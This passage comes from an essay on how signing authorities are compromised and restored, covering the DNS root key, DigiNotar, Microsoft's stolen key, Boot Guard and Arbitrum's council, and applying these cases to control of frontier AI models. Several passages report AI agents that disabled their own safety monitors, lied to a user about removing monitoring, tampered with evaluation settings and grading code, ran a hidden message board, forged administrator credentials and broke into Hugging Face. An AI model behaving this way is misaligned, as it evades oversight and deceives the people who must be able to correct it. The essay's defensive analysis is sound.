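or about one in eleven million. But the calculation treats everyone as independent, and the administrator, witness and controllers answer to the same management. If that management ordered them to misuse the key and they obeyed, only the officers would stand in the way. The chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 1 in 270.

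### If somebody steals the key

A thief with a copy of the root key could sign a list of keys that includes their own zone key, and then forge the answer for any name on the internet. They would still have to get the forgeries to resolvers, for example by intercepting traffic, because Verisign and the twelve organisations that run the root servers would keep publishing the real zone.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) sets out the response. PTI's security team reports the incident to a policy committee of PTI and ICANN representatives, which decides whether to replace the key and how urgently. The committee's chair notifies Verisign and works out a schedule with it, though Verisign's role is advisory. PTI must tell the public within 48 hours.

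If PTI can't hold a ceremony soon enough, it must generate an interim key by "the best available means" and publish it as a trust anchor, also within 48 hours. It must schedule a ceremony within 90 days to create the permanent replacement. Resolver operators get at least 30 days' notice before Verisign may publish a key list that relies on the new key alone. At that point PTI revokes the old key if it still can.

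The thief can therefore use the stolen key for about a month, even if the recovery goes to plan. PTI could revoke the key on the first day, but resolvers that trusted no other key would then treat the whole root as unsigned. A resolver needs at least thirty days to adopt a new key automatically under RFC 5011. IANA expects this automatic update to work only "in favorable circumstances", and a thief who can interfere with a resolver's traffic may be able to stop it from working.

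In the companion document, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff responding to a stolen key destroy the existing key "if possible" before they generate a new one. This could make matters worse, because the rollover plan requires PTI to revoke a stolen key that it still holds, and PTI can't do that after destroying its own copy. Unless staff signed the revocation first, resolvers would keep trusting the thief's copy until somebody removed the key by hand. The rollover plan uses a safer order, in which PTI destroys the old key only after the change is complete.

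### If nobody has the key

If every hardware module fails but a facility and the backups are intact, PTI calls in the share holders, rebuilds the same key in a new module, and continues signing. Resolver operators don't have to do anything.

If the backups don't work, or fewer than five share holders can come, PTI has to make a new key. If the lost key was the only one that resolvers trusted, nobody can sign a list that introduces the new key or revokes the old one. Verisign's remaining signatures can't do either, because each covers a list that PTI wrote before the loss.

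Each resolver operator has to install the new trust anchor by hand or get it from a software vendor. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes a tool that fetches and verifies the root's trust anchors, and vendors often include trust anchors in their regular updates. A resolver that does not get the new anchor stops working, because it can no longer validate any chain of trust that starts at the root.

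In the April 2025 edition of its practice statement, PTI still proposes to leave a lost key on the list for ten days and then mark it as revoked. This can't be done, as the rollover plan has stated since 2019.

If PTI discovers the loss at a ceremony held on the last permitted day, Verisign has 33 days of signatures left. PTI may need two days to publish an interim key, and operators are entitled to 30 days' notice, which leaves one day to spare. PTI usually allows more time. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists a ceremony on 12 November 2026 for the quarter that begins 50 days later, on 1 January, so a loss discovered at that ceremony would leave about 18 days to spare. But if operators needed more time than the remaining signatures allowed, nobody could extend those signatures, because only the lost key could make new ones.

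### When the officers can't attend

PTI can also have a working key but be unable to hold a normal ceremony. The requirement for a minimum number of outside officers has already caused delays. PTI had hoped to replace the root key in 2021, but the pandemic kept the outside representatives from travelling, and PTI didn't return to ordinary face-to-face ceremonies until 2022. In the meantime, according to ICANN, people attended ceremonies remotely.

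Under the disaster procedure, PTI should first try to find another date before the signatures expire. If it can't, the officers can send their metal keys by courier in tamper-evident packaging, with a record of everyone who handled them. If there isn't time for that, staff may drill open the safe deposit boxes, take out the credentials and sign without the officers. They have to notify the officers beforehand, film the event and make written attestations.

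If no secure facility is accessible, staff may generate a temporary key in a hardware module elsewhere. Once conditions return to normal, PTI holds an extraordinary ceremony to create a proper key and issue new credentials.

In April 2020 PTI added the gentler option of signing further ahead when it expects a long interruption. Executives of PTI, ICANN and Verisign must approve this. PTI keeps the extra signatures confidential, stores them in a facility and at an off-site location, and gives them to Verisign as they come due. A larger reserve makes the loss of a key less urgent, but a thief who stole it could replay an old signed list to hide a later revocation from a resolver, as in Hardaker and Kumari's attack.

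These fallbacks depart from PTI's ordinary policy, which requires three outside officers to activate the key and a planned ceremony to create a new key. The practice statement permits such "variances" in a disaster if PTI limits them to what signing requires, gets its management's consent, and documents and announces them. PTI's managers therefore approve exceptions to rules that exist partly to restrain PTI.

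| Route | Outsiders who must take part | What resolver operators must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ceremony | Three of seven crypto officers | Nothing |
| Restoring the key from backup | Five of seven share holders, and three officers to sign | Nothing |
| Drilling the deposit boxes | None | Nothing |
| Temporary key made outside the facility | None | Install the new key |

Drilling the boxes is probably easier to abuse than making a temporary key in an unplanned location. Resolver operators have to choose to install a temporary key, and they can ask questions first. A signature made with the drilled-out credentials comes from a key that resolvers already trust, and nothing in the signature shows that the officers were absent. The film, the attestations and the annual audit might expose an abuse, but only after resolvers had accepted the signature.

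The officers' absence also weakens the checks on a temporary key. One approved way for PTI to distribute a new trust anchor is to give proof of it to the ceremony's witnesses, who can then pass it on to their own communities. This lets operators confirm a key without relying on PTI's website. If PTI makes a key without outside witnesses, operators lose that second source.

### Two planned replacements

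PTI has never had to carry out an emergency replacement of the root key. The planned ones are the nearest thing to a test. PTI aims to replace the key every five years, but as APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) notes, it has taken longer in practice. (APNIC is the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

ICANN scheduled the first replacement of the root key for October 2017, then postponed it for a year because the data about resolvers' readiness was hard to interpret. The data came from resolvers that report to the root servers which keys they trust. These reports don't show how many people depend on a resolver, so one that serves millions of customers can look the same as a forgotten test machine.

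The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. Resolvers keep a copy of the root's key list for up to 48 hours, so they received the new signature at different times over two days. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) describes measurements in which the new signature gradually replaced the old one over that period. ICANN, quoted by APNIC Labs, said it had heard of only two internet providers with outages that the change might have caused, and it had not yet established the cause of either outage.

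The second replacement took longer to prepare. PTI generated a successor key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware modules that held it were nearing the end of their supported life. PTI generated another key, KSK-2024, in April 2024 and added it to the root zone on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that follow RFC 5011 began to trust it about a month later. PTI first used it on 11 October 2026, 21 months after adding it to the zone.

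In *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (July 2026), Wessels and Arends described the work as largely invisible to the public. ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send in reports were ready by then.

On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change to the new key had gone as planned. It had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. The share of users whose resolvers validate signatures stayed steady through the change, although an estimated 60 million users used resolvers that had reported not trusting the new key.

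These two findings are hard to reconcile if the reports were accurate. A resolver that trusted only the old key should have started failing within two days, and an outage for 60 million people would have been hard to miss. Some operators may have fixed their resolvers in time, and some users probably had a second resolver to fall back on. Many of the reports may also have been misleading, as in 2017. Even after 21 months, PTI couldn't know in advance who would be cut off.

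One operator in Bulgaria stopped validating DNSSEC signatures. This is the quickest repair for an operator whose resolver has the wrong key. Names start working again at once, but users lose their protection against forged answers.

### Thirty days instead of twenty-one months

In an emergency, operators would have about a twentieth of the time they had before the planned change in October 2026. In both 2018 and 2026, PTI still had the old key and could use it to introduce the new one, so many resolvers updated themselves. Vendors also had time to ship the new key in ordinary software updates. If PTI had lost the old key, resolvers could not update themselves this way, and operators would have to act within weeks, including those who had forgotten that their resolver validates signatures.

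Many operators would miss the deadline. Once their customers began to complain, some would install the new key, but others would switch validation off, which is quicker and doesn't require knowing what went wrong. The internet would probably keep working, but with far fewer operators checking signatures. If the emergency had begun with a stolen key, the thief could then send forged answers to the customers of operators who had stopped checking, without needing a key.

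The two smooth replacements are therefore weak evidence that the emergency plan would work, but better evidence for distributing a second key long before anyone needs it. When IANA announced KSK-2024, it described a standby period of nearly two years before the key's first use. If PTI had lost the old key in the summer of 2026, it could have moved to KSK-2024 without asking most operators to do anything. The protection was incomplete because PTI kept both keys in its own facilities. PTI had generated KSK-2024 on new hardware modules, so a fault in the old ones would have been unlikely to destroy both keys, but a burglar might have stolen both.

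PTI can still reverse the change by returning to the old key, until it revokes that key on 11 January 2027. After that, resolvers will trust only KSK-2024. PTI plans to delete the old key on 29 April 2027 and generate the next one, KSK-2027, the following day. KSK-2024 took more than eight months to get from generation into the root zone. If KSK-2027 takes as long, resolvers won't trust it until early 2028. The root would have no standby key for about a year, and if PTI lost KSK-2024 in that time, every operator of a validating resolver would need a new trust anchor from outside the DNS.

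## Deciding that the authority is compromised, and cutting it off

PTI's emergency timetable starts when PTI learns that somebody has stolen the root key. Key owners often learn of a theft late. In 2023 an intruder read senior American officials' email for at least six weeks with the help of a signing key stolen from Microsoft, and Microsoft found out only after a customer contacted it. A thief can keep using a stolen key until somebody declares a compromise and the key is revoked.

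### A stolen key at Microsoft

When someone logs in to a Microsoft mailbox, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short signed message that the mail server accepts as proof of who they are. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes how a hacking group linked to China used a key from 2016 to sign its own tokens. The key belonged to the system for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let tokens signed with it also open business and government mailboxes. The group got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

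The State Department's analysts noticed the intrusion on 15 June through an alert they had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. It had given false alarms before, but the analysts investigated this one and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected a device, and took ten days to realise that they were signing tokens.

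Microsoft could have prevented this without detecting anything by retiring the key in March 2021, as it had planned. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them entirely after that process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no alarm to alert staff to the age of active keys.

Microsoft invalidated the key in late June and cleared stored login data so that tokens already signed with it would stop working too. It did this without knowing how the intruders had got the key. Its investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, and nine months later they had still not established which was right. If Microsoft had waited for an explanation, the intruders might still have been reading the mail. But without one, the Cyber Safety Review Board could not rule out that the intruders had taken other keys.

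Revoking the key also helped investigators work out how far the intrusion had spread. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the key, so every new token that carried its signature had to come from the intruder, who kept trying to use it. British officials worried that shutting down compromised systems could instead deprive them of evidence, so they had to weigh a shutdown against leaving the systems running to study the intruder and make sure the fix had worked.

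### What counts as evidence

The best evidence in the Microsoft case was a valid signature that Microsoft's identity system had never made. A similar mismatch exposed a breach at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011. A certificate authority signs certificates, which assure a browser that a public key belongs to, say, google.com. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the security firm Fox-IT's investigation of the breach. An intruder reached DigiNotar's signing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. On 19 July a routine test, which had been out of order until that day, found certificates that did not match DigiNotar's office records.

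An AI developer could regularly compare the weights and prompts running on its servers with the ones its reviewers approved. This would catch insiders as well as intruders. In May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt without forging a login. By xAI's account, the change bypassed review, so the running prompt no longer matched the approved one. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten review, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. Outsiders can check the published prompts for odd changes, but they have to take xAI's word that those prompts are the ones in use.

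The reliability of such checks depends on the records they use. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that suspicious entries were useful hints, but that their absence proved nothing.

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 raise the same difficulty. ABC News reported that on 3 October an AI agent switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason. In a case discovered three days later, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its monitoring and then told the user it had not. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. OpenAI said the agents might just have been too persistent,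 in a benign way, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

Staff who receive no alerts can't tell whether the system is working normally or isn't being monitored. One remedy is for each monitor to send a regular signal to a separate system, which raises an alarm if the signal stops.

Test results can mislead in the same way. The newsletter issue *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of events on 19 July, in which five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code on the company's research computers. If agents can alter the tests, a good score is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

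How much evidence is enough depends on what the declaration will set in motion. Let p be the probability that the authority is compromised, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of failing to act on a real one. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised in any week, and an alarm sounds in 90% of the weeks with a compromise and 1% of the weeks without one. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a compromise is

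p = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 8%

If leaving an intruder in place does 20 times as much harm as halting the model needlessly for a day, the developer should halt the model when the probability of compromise is above 1/21, or about 5%. If wrongly replacing the developer does as much harm as leaving an intruder in place, replacement needs a probability above 50%. These numbers are invented, but a halt will usually need much less evidence than a transfer of power because a halt is easy to reverse. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts follows the same reasoning.

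### Who may declare a compromise

The holder of an authority usually knows the most about it but has reasons to stay quiet. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found in July without telling Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, even though some were for Mozilla's own website. It went public only at the end of August, after a Gmail user in Iran reported a Chrome warning on a support forum. Until it was more certain of the cause, Microsoft was also reluctant to share data with the US government's cybersecurity agency.

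Mozilla therefore decided for itself to stop trusting DigiNotar permanently. Its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons: DigiNotar had kept silent for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year, Mozilla had continued to trust another authority, Comodo, which had also issued false certificates but had contained the problem and reported it immediately. The distinction is sensible because fewer authorities would admit to a breach if browser makers removed every one that did.

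In a comment on Mozilla's announcement, a reader, Ken Dawber, objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner and harming DigiNotar's innocent customers. He wanted outside parties to judge the case while another competent authority took temporary control. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that a new manager could not call back the false certificates, that DigiNotar had no right to a place on Mozilla's list, and that anyone who disagreed could use another browser.

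The last point is weaker for a frontier model. A cloud provider may also be entitled to decide what it runs, but if only one or two providers host a model, their decision binds all its users. Dawber's demand for an outside judge is more compelling in that case.

Outside assessors might supply some of the evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They may see a compromise that the public cannot. But an assessor's declaration that the authority is compromised takes effect only if a relying party, such as the cloud provider, has agreed beforehand to act on it.

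### A procedure for a disputed declaration

A rival, a hostile official or a thief could falsely allege a compromise to shut the model down or push out its rightful holder. The rightful holder therefore needs a way to dispute the allegation, and accusers need to know that a thief who has taken the authority can't end the matter by disputing it too.

Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution covers a similar dispute, over whether a President is fit to govern. As the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 214* explains, the Vice President and a majority of either the Cabinet or another body that Congress chooses by law can start the process by sending the leaders of both Houses of Congress a written declaration that the President can't do the job. The Vice President becomes Acting President at once, without having to prove anything first.

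The President can reply in writing that no inability exists, and will then return to power unless the accusers repeat their declaration within four days. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide the matter, and must assemble within 48 hours if it isn't in session. According to Justia's *Twenty-Fifth Amendment of the US Constitution*, the Vice President continues as Acting President only if two-thirds of both Houses find the President unable to serve. Otherwise the President resumes office.

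The procedure limits how much a false declaration can achieve. Suppose the President objects on day 0 while Congress is in recess. The accusers can wait until day 4, Congress can take until day 6 to assemble, and the vote can come as late as day 27. A Vice President with no support in Congress might hold power for about four weeks but could not keep it, because just over a third of either House is enough to restore the President. The deadlines also prevent Congress from leaving a President suspended by failing to vote.

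Nobody used section 4 in the amendment's first fifty years, so its merits are mostly untested. The Cabinet is a doubtful check because the President appoints its members, who may be too loyal to act. Allowing another body to act in the Cabinet's place partly addresses this, but the Vice President must still take part. A panel of a developer's own executives would have the same weakness as a Cabinet.

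The procedure would need some changes for a dispute over an AI model. Congress knows who the President is, but a panel that receives an objection in a developer's name has to check through a separate channel that it came from the developer and not from someone else with the developer's passwords. The temporary holder of authority also would not need full powers. The Vice President must govern during a dispute because a country needs a working government, but a panel could keep the model halted while it decided.

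Restoring the old holder by default is also riskier here. Courts, elections and Congress can limit the damage if a President returns wrongly, but a thief who regains access because a panel missed its deadline can copy the weights within the first hour. It would be safer to let the halt lapse at the deadline only if someone has confirmed the developer's identity and replaced its credentials. A hostile panel could abuse that condition by never confirming anything, so the developer would need a way to appeal.

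### Removing an authority from above

A browser comes with a list of certificate authorities it trusts, and the browser's maker controls the list. This let browser makers cut off DigiNotar without its cooperation. According to CISA's *Fraudulent DigiNotar SSL Certificate* (2011), a US government alert, Microsoft removed DigiNotar from the list Windows uses, and Mozilla, Google and Apple issued updates.

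DigiNotar had already tried the milder measure of revoking the false certificates one by one as it found them, but it missed one covering Google's sites. Its staff believed by the end of July that they had contained the breach. During August an attacker used the missed certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

DigiNotar could not have made a reliable list of false certificates, because the intruder had controlled all eight of its signing servers and might have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as real ones. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar switched from a list of bad certificates to a list of known good ones. When a browser checked a certificate, DigiNotar's server would now confirm it as valid only if it was on that list. This dealt with false certificates nobody had found yet, except those that copied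 the details of real ones, and it protected only people whose browsers made the check.

Removing DigiNotar from a browser's list of trusted authorities was not enough either. Mozilla (2011) explained in a security advisory that DigiNotar's certificates could still pass if another trusted authority had vouched for it. Mozilla therefore put DigiNotar's own certificate back in Firefox, marked so that the browser would reject it. RFC 5011 likewise distinguishes a missing key from a revoked one.

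Dutch public bodies depended on DigiNotar's certificates, which slowed the process of cutting it off. The government's computer emergency team at first judged that these certificates were safe because DigiNotar issued them separately. Mozilla exempted them at the government's request, then withdrew the exemption within days, when an audit showed that the assessment was wrong. On 3 September the Dutch state withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and appointed a director to run it. But the government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, after DigiNotar had gone bankrupt, and most of the rest followed on 1 November. Even then, the tax authority kept some of its certificates, with extra security.

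A model that hospitals or ministries relied on would have defenders of the same kind, some of them sincere. Cutting the model off will be easier if its users already have a substitute.

### Keys that nobody can withdraw

Browser makers could act because they could update their users' software. Intel designed Boot Guard so that nobody could make the equivalent change. Boot Guard checks a computer's firmware, the software that runs before the operating system. The computer's maker burns a hash of its public key into fuses in the hardware, and at start-up the machine accepts only firmware whose signatures lead back to that key.

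In 2023 criminals who had broken into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI published its files, including private keys for Intel Boot Guard. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counted 166 affected products, while Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* reported 116. The leak also affected devices from other companies, such as Lenovo and Supermicro. Anyone with the right key can sign altered firmware that passes Boot Guard's check, though they still need a way to install it.

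The owners of those machines can't make them reject the key, because the hash "is fused in the platform hardware and it cannot be changed" (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025, *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*). The leak will matter for as long as people use the machines. Another set of Boot Guard keys, from the manufacturer Clevo, came to light in March 2025.

The hash is stored in fuses because if software could rewrite it, an intruder could replace it with one for their own key. The same permanence prevents the owner from replacing the hash after the key leaks. Designers could reduce this problem by burning in several hashes, with further fuses to retire each one, but they would have to do so before selling the machine.

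Replaceable lists have problems too. Secure Boot checks the next stage of start-up against a list of forbidden software, and companies can update this list. Matrosov and Pagani report that Microsoft blocked some vulnerable programs in July 2024, but the update did not reach the industry's shared list. For about six months, devices that depended on that list kept accepting programs that attackers knew how to exploit.

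Anyone who wants AI chips to check signatures on a model's weights has to choose whether to make the developer's key permanent. An intruder can't remove a permanent key, but nobody can replace it.

### Authority that lapses unless renewed

An issuer can avoid having to notify everyone of a revocation by issuing credentials that expire quickly. To cut someone off, it stops renewing their credential. A relying party needs only a clock and the issuer's public key to check that a credential is still valid, so an intruder who blocks the issuer's messages can't make the relying party accept an expired one.

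Suppose a credential is valid for a time V and its holder renews it every R. If the issuer refuses further renewals, a thief with a copy can use it for at most V. If the issuer fails, honest holders can keep working for at least V − R and at most V. If V is 24 hours and R is 8 hours, the thief has up to a day, and honest holders can work for 16 to 24 hours while the issuer is repaired. If V is one hour, the thief has at most an hour, but a longer issuer outage stops everyone. No choice of V and R can limit a thief to an hour and also keep honest holders working through an outage of more than a day, because both hold the same credential.

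Expiry means that losing the issuer eventually stops everything that depends on it. The DNS root has this problem with its 21-day signatures. Expiry also gives no protection if a thief takes the issuer's own key, because the thief can then renew whatever they like.

An expiry date has no effect unless a relying party enforces it. Microsoft's retirement date for its 2016 key was only a plan. Matrosov and Pagani examined the certificates for one Intel firmware component across a large collection of devices and found that 68% had expired. They did not consider this a vulnerability, but it suggests that manufacturers readily overlook an expiry date when nothing breaks.

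For a frontier model, a cloud provider could agree to run the weights only while it held a current authorisation, which the developer and an outside body would both have to sign each day. If the developer collapsed, or the outside body became alarmed and withheld its signature, the model would stop within a day without anyone first having to persuade others to stop it. Either signer could also stop a widely used service by doing nothing, and an attacker could do the same by disabling either signer. Requiring signatures from only a set number of several outside bodies would reduce that risk. An emergency account could restart the service, but it would give attackers another way in.

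### Cutting off access to a frontier model

A developer that discovers an intruder can stop serving the model, cancel credentials, suspend training and ask its cloud provider to freeze its accounts, but each of these measures is incomplete.

| What to cut off | Who can do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | The developer or the cloud provider | Any copies elsewhere, and any changes to the weights |
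| Credentials of staff and agents | Whoever runs the login system | Open sessions, and credentials the intruder has created |
| The developer's cloud accounts | The cloud provider | Machines that the developer owns |
| Weights already copied | Nobody | A working model, if the thief has enough hardware |

OpenAI's experience in July 2026 shows how a developer can cut off too little. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agents had been using a message board they had built inside the company's systems. An outage they caused in early July led staff to discover it. By 6 July OpenAI had cleared the board, fixed the flaw behind it and resumed training, believing the problem was over. Two days later the agents had rebuilt the board by a different method, and they later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

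DigiNotar had made much the same mistake. It revoked the fraudulent certificates it had found and assumed there were no others. A developer that doesn't know what an intruder holds should therefore cancel every credential and issue new ones only to people and programs that someone can vouch for. It has to replace the key that signs credentials first, because an intruder who still has a working key can forge new credentials. OpenAI's agents had used such a key to forge administrator credentials.

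This would stop most work at the company for a while, which is a strong reason to try something smaller first. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath's report that OpenAI later paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold until new safeguards were ready. OpenAI was still in charge of its own systems when it made those decisions. If an intruder had taken over the accounts of the people who give such orders, the cloud provider would have to act. A developer running the model in its own data centres would have no outside provider to do this.

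Stopping a model doesn't reveal whether anyone has altered it. Somebody has to check the weights before starting it again.

### Copies on other people's machines

None of these measures works against a thief who has copied the weights and runs them on other hardware. Some researchers have proposed controlling the hardware instead. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, described a scheme called offline licensing. An issuer would sign a licence allowing a particular chip to do a limited amount of computing. The chip would check the signature against a built-in key, count the work it did, and stop or slow down when the allowance ran out. The issuer would disable a thief's chips by refusing to renew their licences.

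The licence would apply only to the chip, so a thief who rented licensed chips, or owned some that the issuer had no reason to suspect, could run stolen model weights on them. The scheme would not cover chips sold before it began unless their makers could add the checks by an update. The built-in key would also have Boot Guard's defect. If the matching private key leaked, anybody could write licences, and there would be no way to stop them because the built-in key is permanent.

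Licensing would also create a new authority, the issuer, and whoever controlled it could shut down computing for every developer that used the chips. If the issuer were lost, all those chips would stop as their allowances ran out, including the ones running unaffected models.

A narrower approach is to keep the weights encrypted and let chips decrypt them only inside approved systems, so that a thief who copies the encrypted file can't use it. This requires no authority over the world's chips, but it fails if the thief also gets the decryption key or copies the weights after decryption. *AI Security Priorities* proposes research of this kind. Until such research produces working protection, a developer can stop serving a stolen model to its own customers but can't stop the thief from running it.

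## Emergency access and the risk that a recovery route adds

A developer that cancels every credential to shut out an intruder may shut out its own staff too. A broken login system or the departure of the last administrator can also lock staff out. Organisations prepare for this with emergency accounts, known as break-glass accounts. But anyone who steals access to such an account can use it too, so adding a recovery route also adds a way for the system to be compromised.

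### Emergency accounts

Many organisations manage staff logins with Microsoft's Entra ID. Microsoft advises them to keep at least two emergency accounts, each with the Global Administrator role, which carries very broad powers. Its examples of how an organisation can lock itself out include a phone network failure that stops administrators from receiving login codes, and a setup in which every administrator's powers need approval to take effect but nobody is left who can approve them.

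Most of the advice is about keeping the emergency accounts from failing together with the ordinary ones. They exist only in Microsoft's cloud and don't depend on the organisation's own login servers. If administrators normally prove who they are with a phone app, the emergency accounts should use something else, such as a physical security key. The organisation keeps these keys in fireproof safes in separate places, where several authorised people can reach them. The credentials must not expire or be deleted automatically for lack of use.

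The organisation also has to exempt the accounts from rules that block or restrict logins, because such a rule could stop them from working in an emergency. The accounts then have great power and few of the usual checks, so Microsoft's remedy is to have people monitor them. Every login alerts other administrators, and a review team then works out whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and examines what the person did. At least every 90 days, and whenever the relevant staff change, the organisation runs a drill in which staff confirm that the accounts still work, that the alerts go off, and that nobody has registered a personal phone to an account.

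Microsoft tells organisations to change their safe combinations regularly and after anyone with access leaves, but it doesn't tell them to replace an account's credentials after an emergency. That would be a serious gap if the credential were a password, since whoever typed it still knows it. A security key logs the user in without revealing its secret, so returning it to the safe is mostly enough. But anyone who logged in as Global Administrator could have registered a second key or created another account, so the reviewers should look for both.

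These accounts mainly protect against loss of access. They do little against an intruder who has an ordinary Global Administrator's powers, because that intruder could delete or disable them. A backup against compromise therefore has to be outside the control of the people it backs up.

### A council that can act within hours

One backup of that kind exists on Arbitrum One, a blockchain (a record of transactions that many computers maintain together) built on the larger Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its ARB token make up the ArbitrumDAO and govern the blockchain by voting. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* gives the power to change the blockchain's software to these voters and also to a Security Council of 12 people they elect.

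Any nine members of the council can change the software. An emergency change takes effect immediately. A routine change also needs nine signatures, a threshold that voters raised from a lower one, according to a proposal on the voting site Tally. It then waits eight days, about a week more while the decision passes to Ethereum, and another three days. Users who object can withdraw their money during these roughly 18 days. A change that starts with the voters goes through the same waits after the vote and typically takes at least 42 days in all.

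With a threshold of nine out of 12, a thief with eight keys can't act, and the council can still work with three members missing. Any four members can block a decision, so the constitution advises against electing more than three people connected with the same organisation. Voters replace half the council each year, can remove a member early by a five-sixths majority if turnout is high enough, and can abolish the emergency power. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Members* states that members receive $5,000 a month in ARB, keep a hardware device only for this role, and take part in drills.

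The council has used its emergency power several times. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes a software bug found on a test network that could have made computers disagree about the record. The foundation alerted the council at 12:23 pm on 13 October 2025. Eleven of the 12 members joined a call, and the fix was in place at 2:30 pm.

A case in May 2026 came closer to the loss of a correction authority. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for 24 May, a missing check meant that anyone could have used a function in the software that carries voters' decisions to Ethereum to give up the role those decisions depend on. The voters could then no longer have changed the core software. The council blocked this within three days of hearing about it. An attacker's message would have waited in a queue for seven days,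 leaving time to stop it, and the council could have restored the voters' power if the message had got through.

The council has also used the emergency power to freeze stolen money. In April 2026, thieves who had robbed KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, held 30,766 ether (Ethereum's currency) on Arbitrum One, worth $71 million (The Block, *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, 2026). According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for 21 April, the council briefly altered a program on Ethereum so that it could issue a transaction in the thieves' name. The transaction moved the ether to a frozen address, and the council then restored the program. It did the same in October, after a theft of more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the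 council froze ether and ARB worth about $31 million without needing the thief's private key.

The constitution reserves emergency action for "a true security emergency" and gives a critical vulnerability in the blockchain as an example. Neither theft depended on a flaw in Arbitrum One. The example isn't a complete definition, so the council may well have kept to its rules, but it had moved from repairing the system to deciding who could keep money on it. Robby Greenfield, who replied to the foundation's April report, thought the freeze was right and contrasted the council with Aave, a lending service whose voters couldn't react in time to the same theft. But he pointed out that the technique works on any address and doesn't limit the council to recovering stolen funds. Another respondent asked the council to publish the conditions under which it would act.

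Giving the money back takes much longer than freezing it. The theft from Binance began at about 20:05 UTC on 29 October, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), and the council froze its share about four hours later. Binance asked the voters to release the money on 5 November and expected the process to take about 49 days, the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). The vote reached its quorum on 2 December, and CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) noted that a delay of at least 18 days would follow. The difference makes sense because a mistaken freeze delays the owner, while a mistaken release may be impossible to reverse. But the delay depends partly on the council's restraint, since nine members could presumably use the same technique to move the frozen money immediately.

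### When the recovery route is the weak point

For years, many websites let people who had forgotten a password answer a personal question instead. In *Secrets, lies, and account recovery*, Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues (2015) examined how well this worked at Google. The answers were generally much easier to guess than passwords, partly because many people had made them up. In a survey, 37% of those who admitted giving false answers said they did so to make them harder to guess. But people invent answers in predictable ways, so false answers made guessing easier overall.

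The questions also often failed to let the right person in. About 40% of English-speaking users in the United States couldn't remember their answers when they needed them, whereas codes sent by text message worked more than 80% of the time. The questions that might have been the safest, such as a person's first phone number, were the hardest to remember. Bonneau and colleagues concluded that sites shouldn't rely on such questions alone.

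An intruder only has to get through the easier of two routes. If a thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing someone's password and a 1 in 100 chance of guessing the answer to their security question, a better password barely reduces the thief's chance of getting in.

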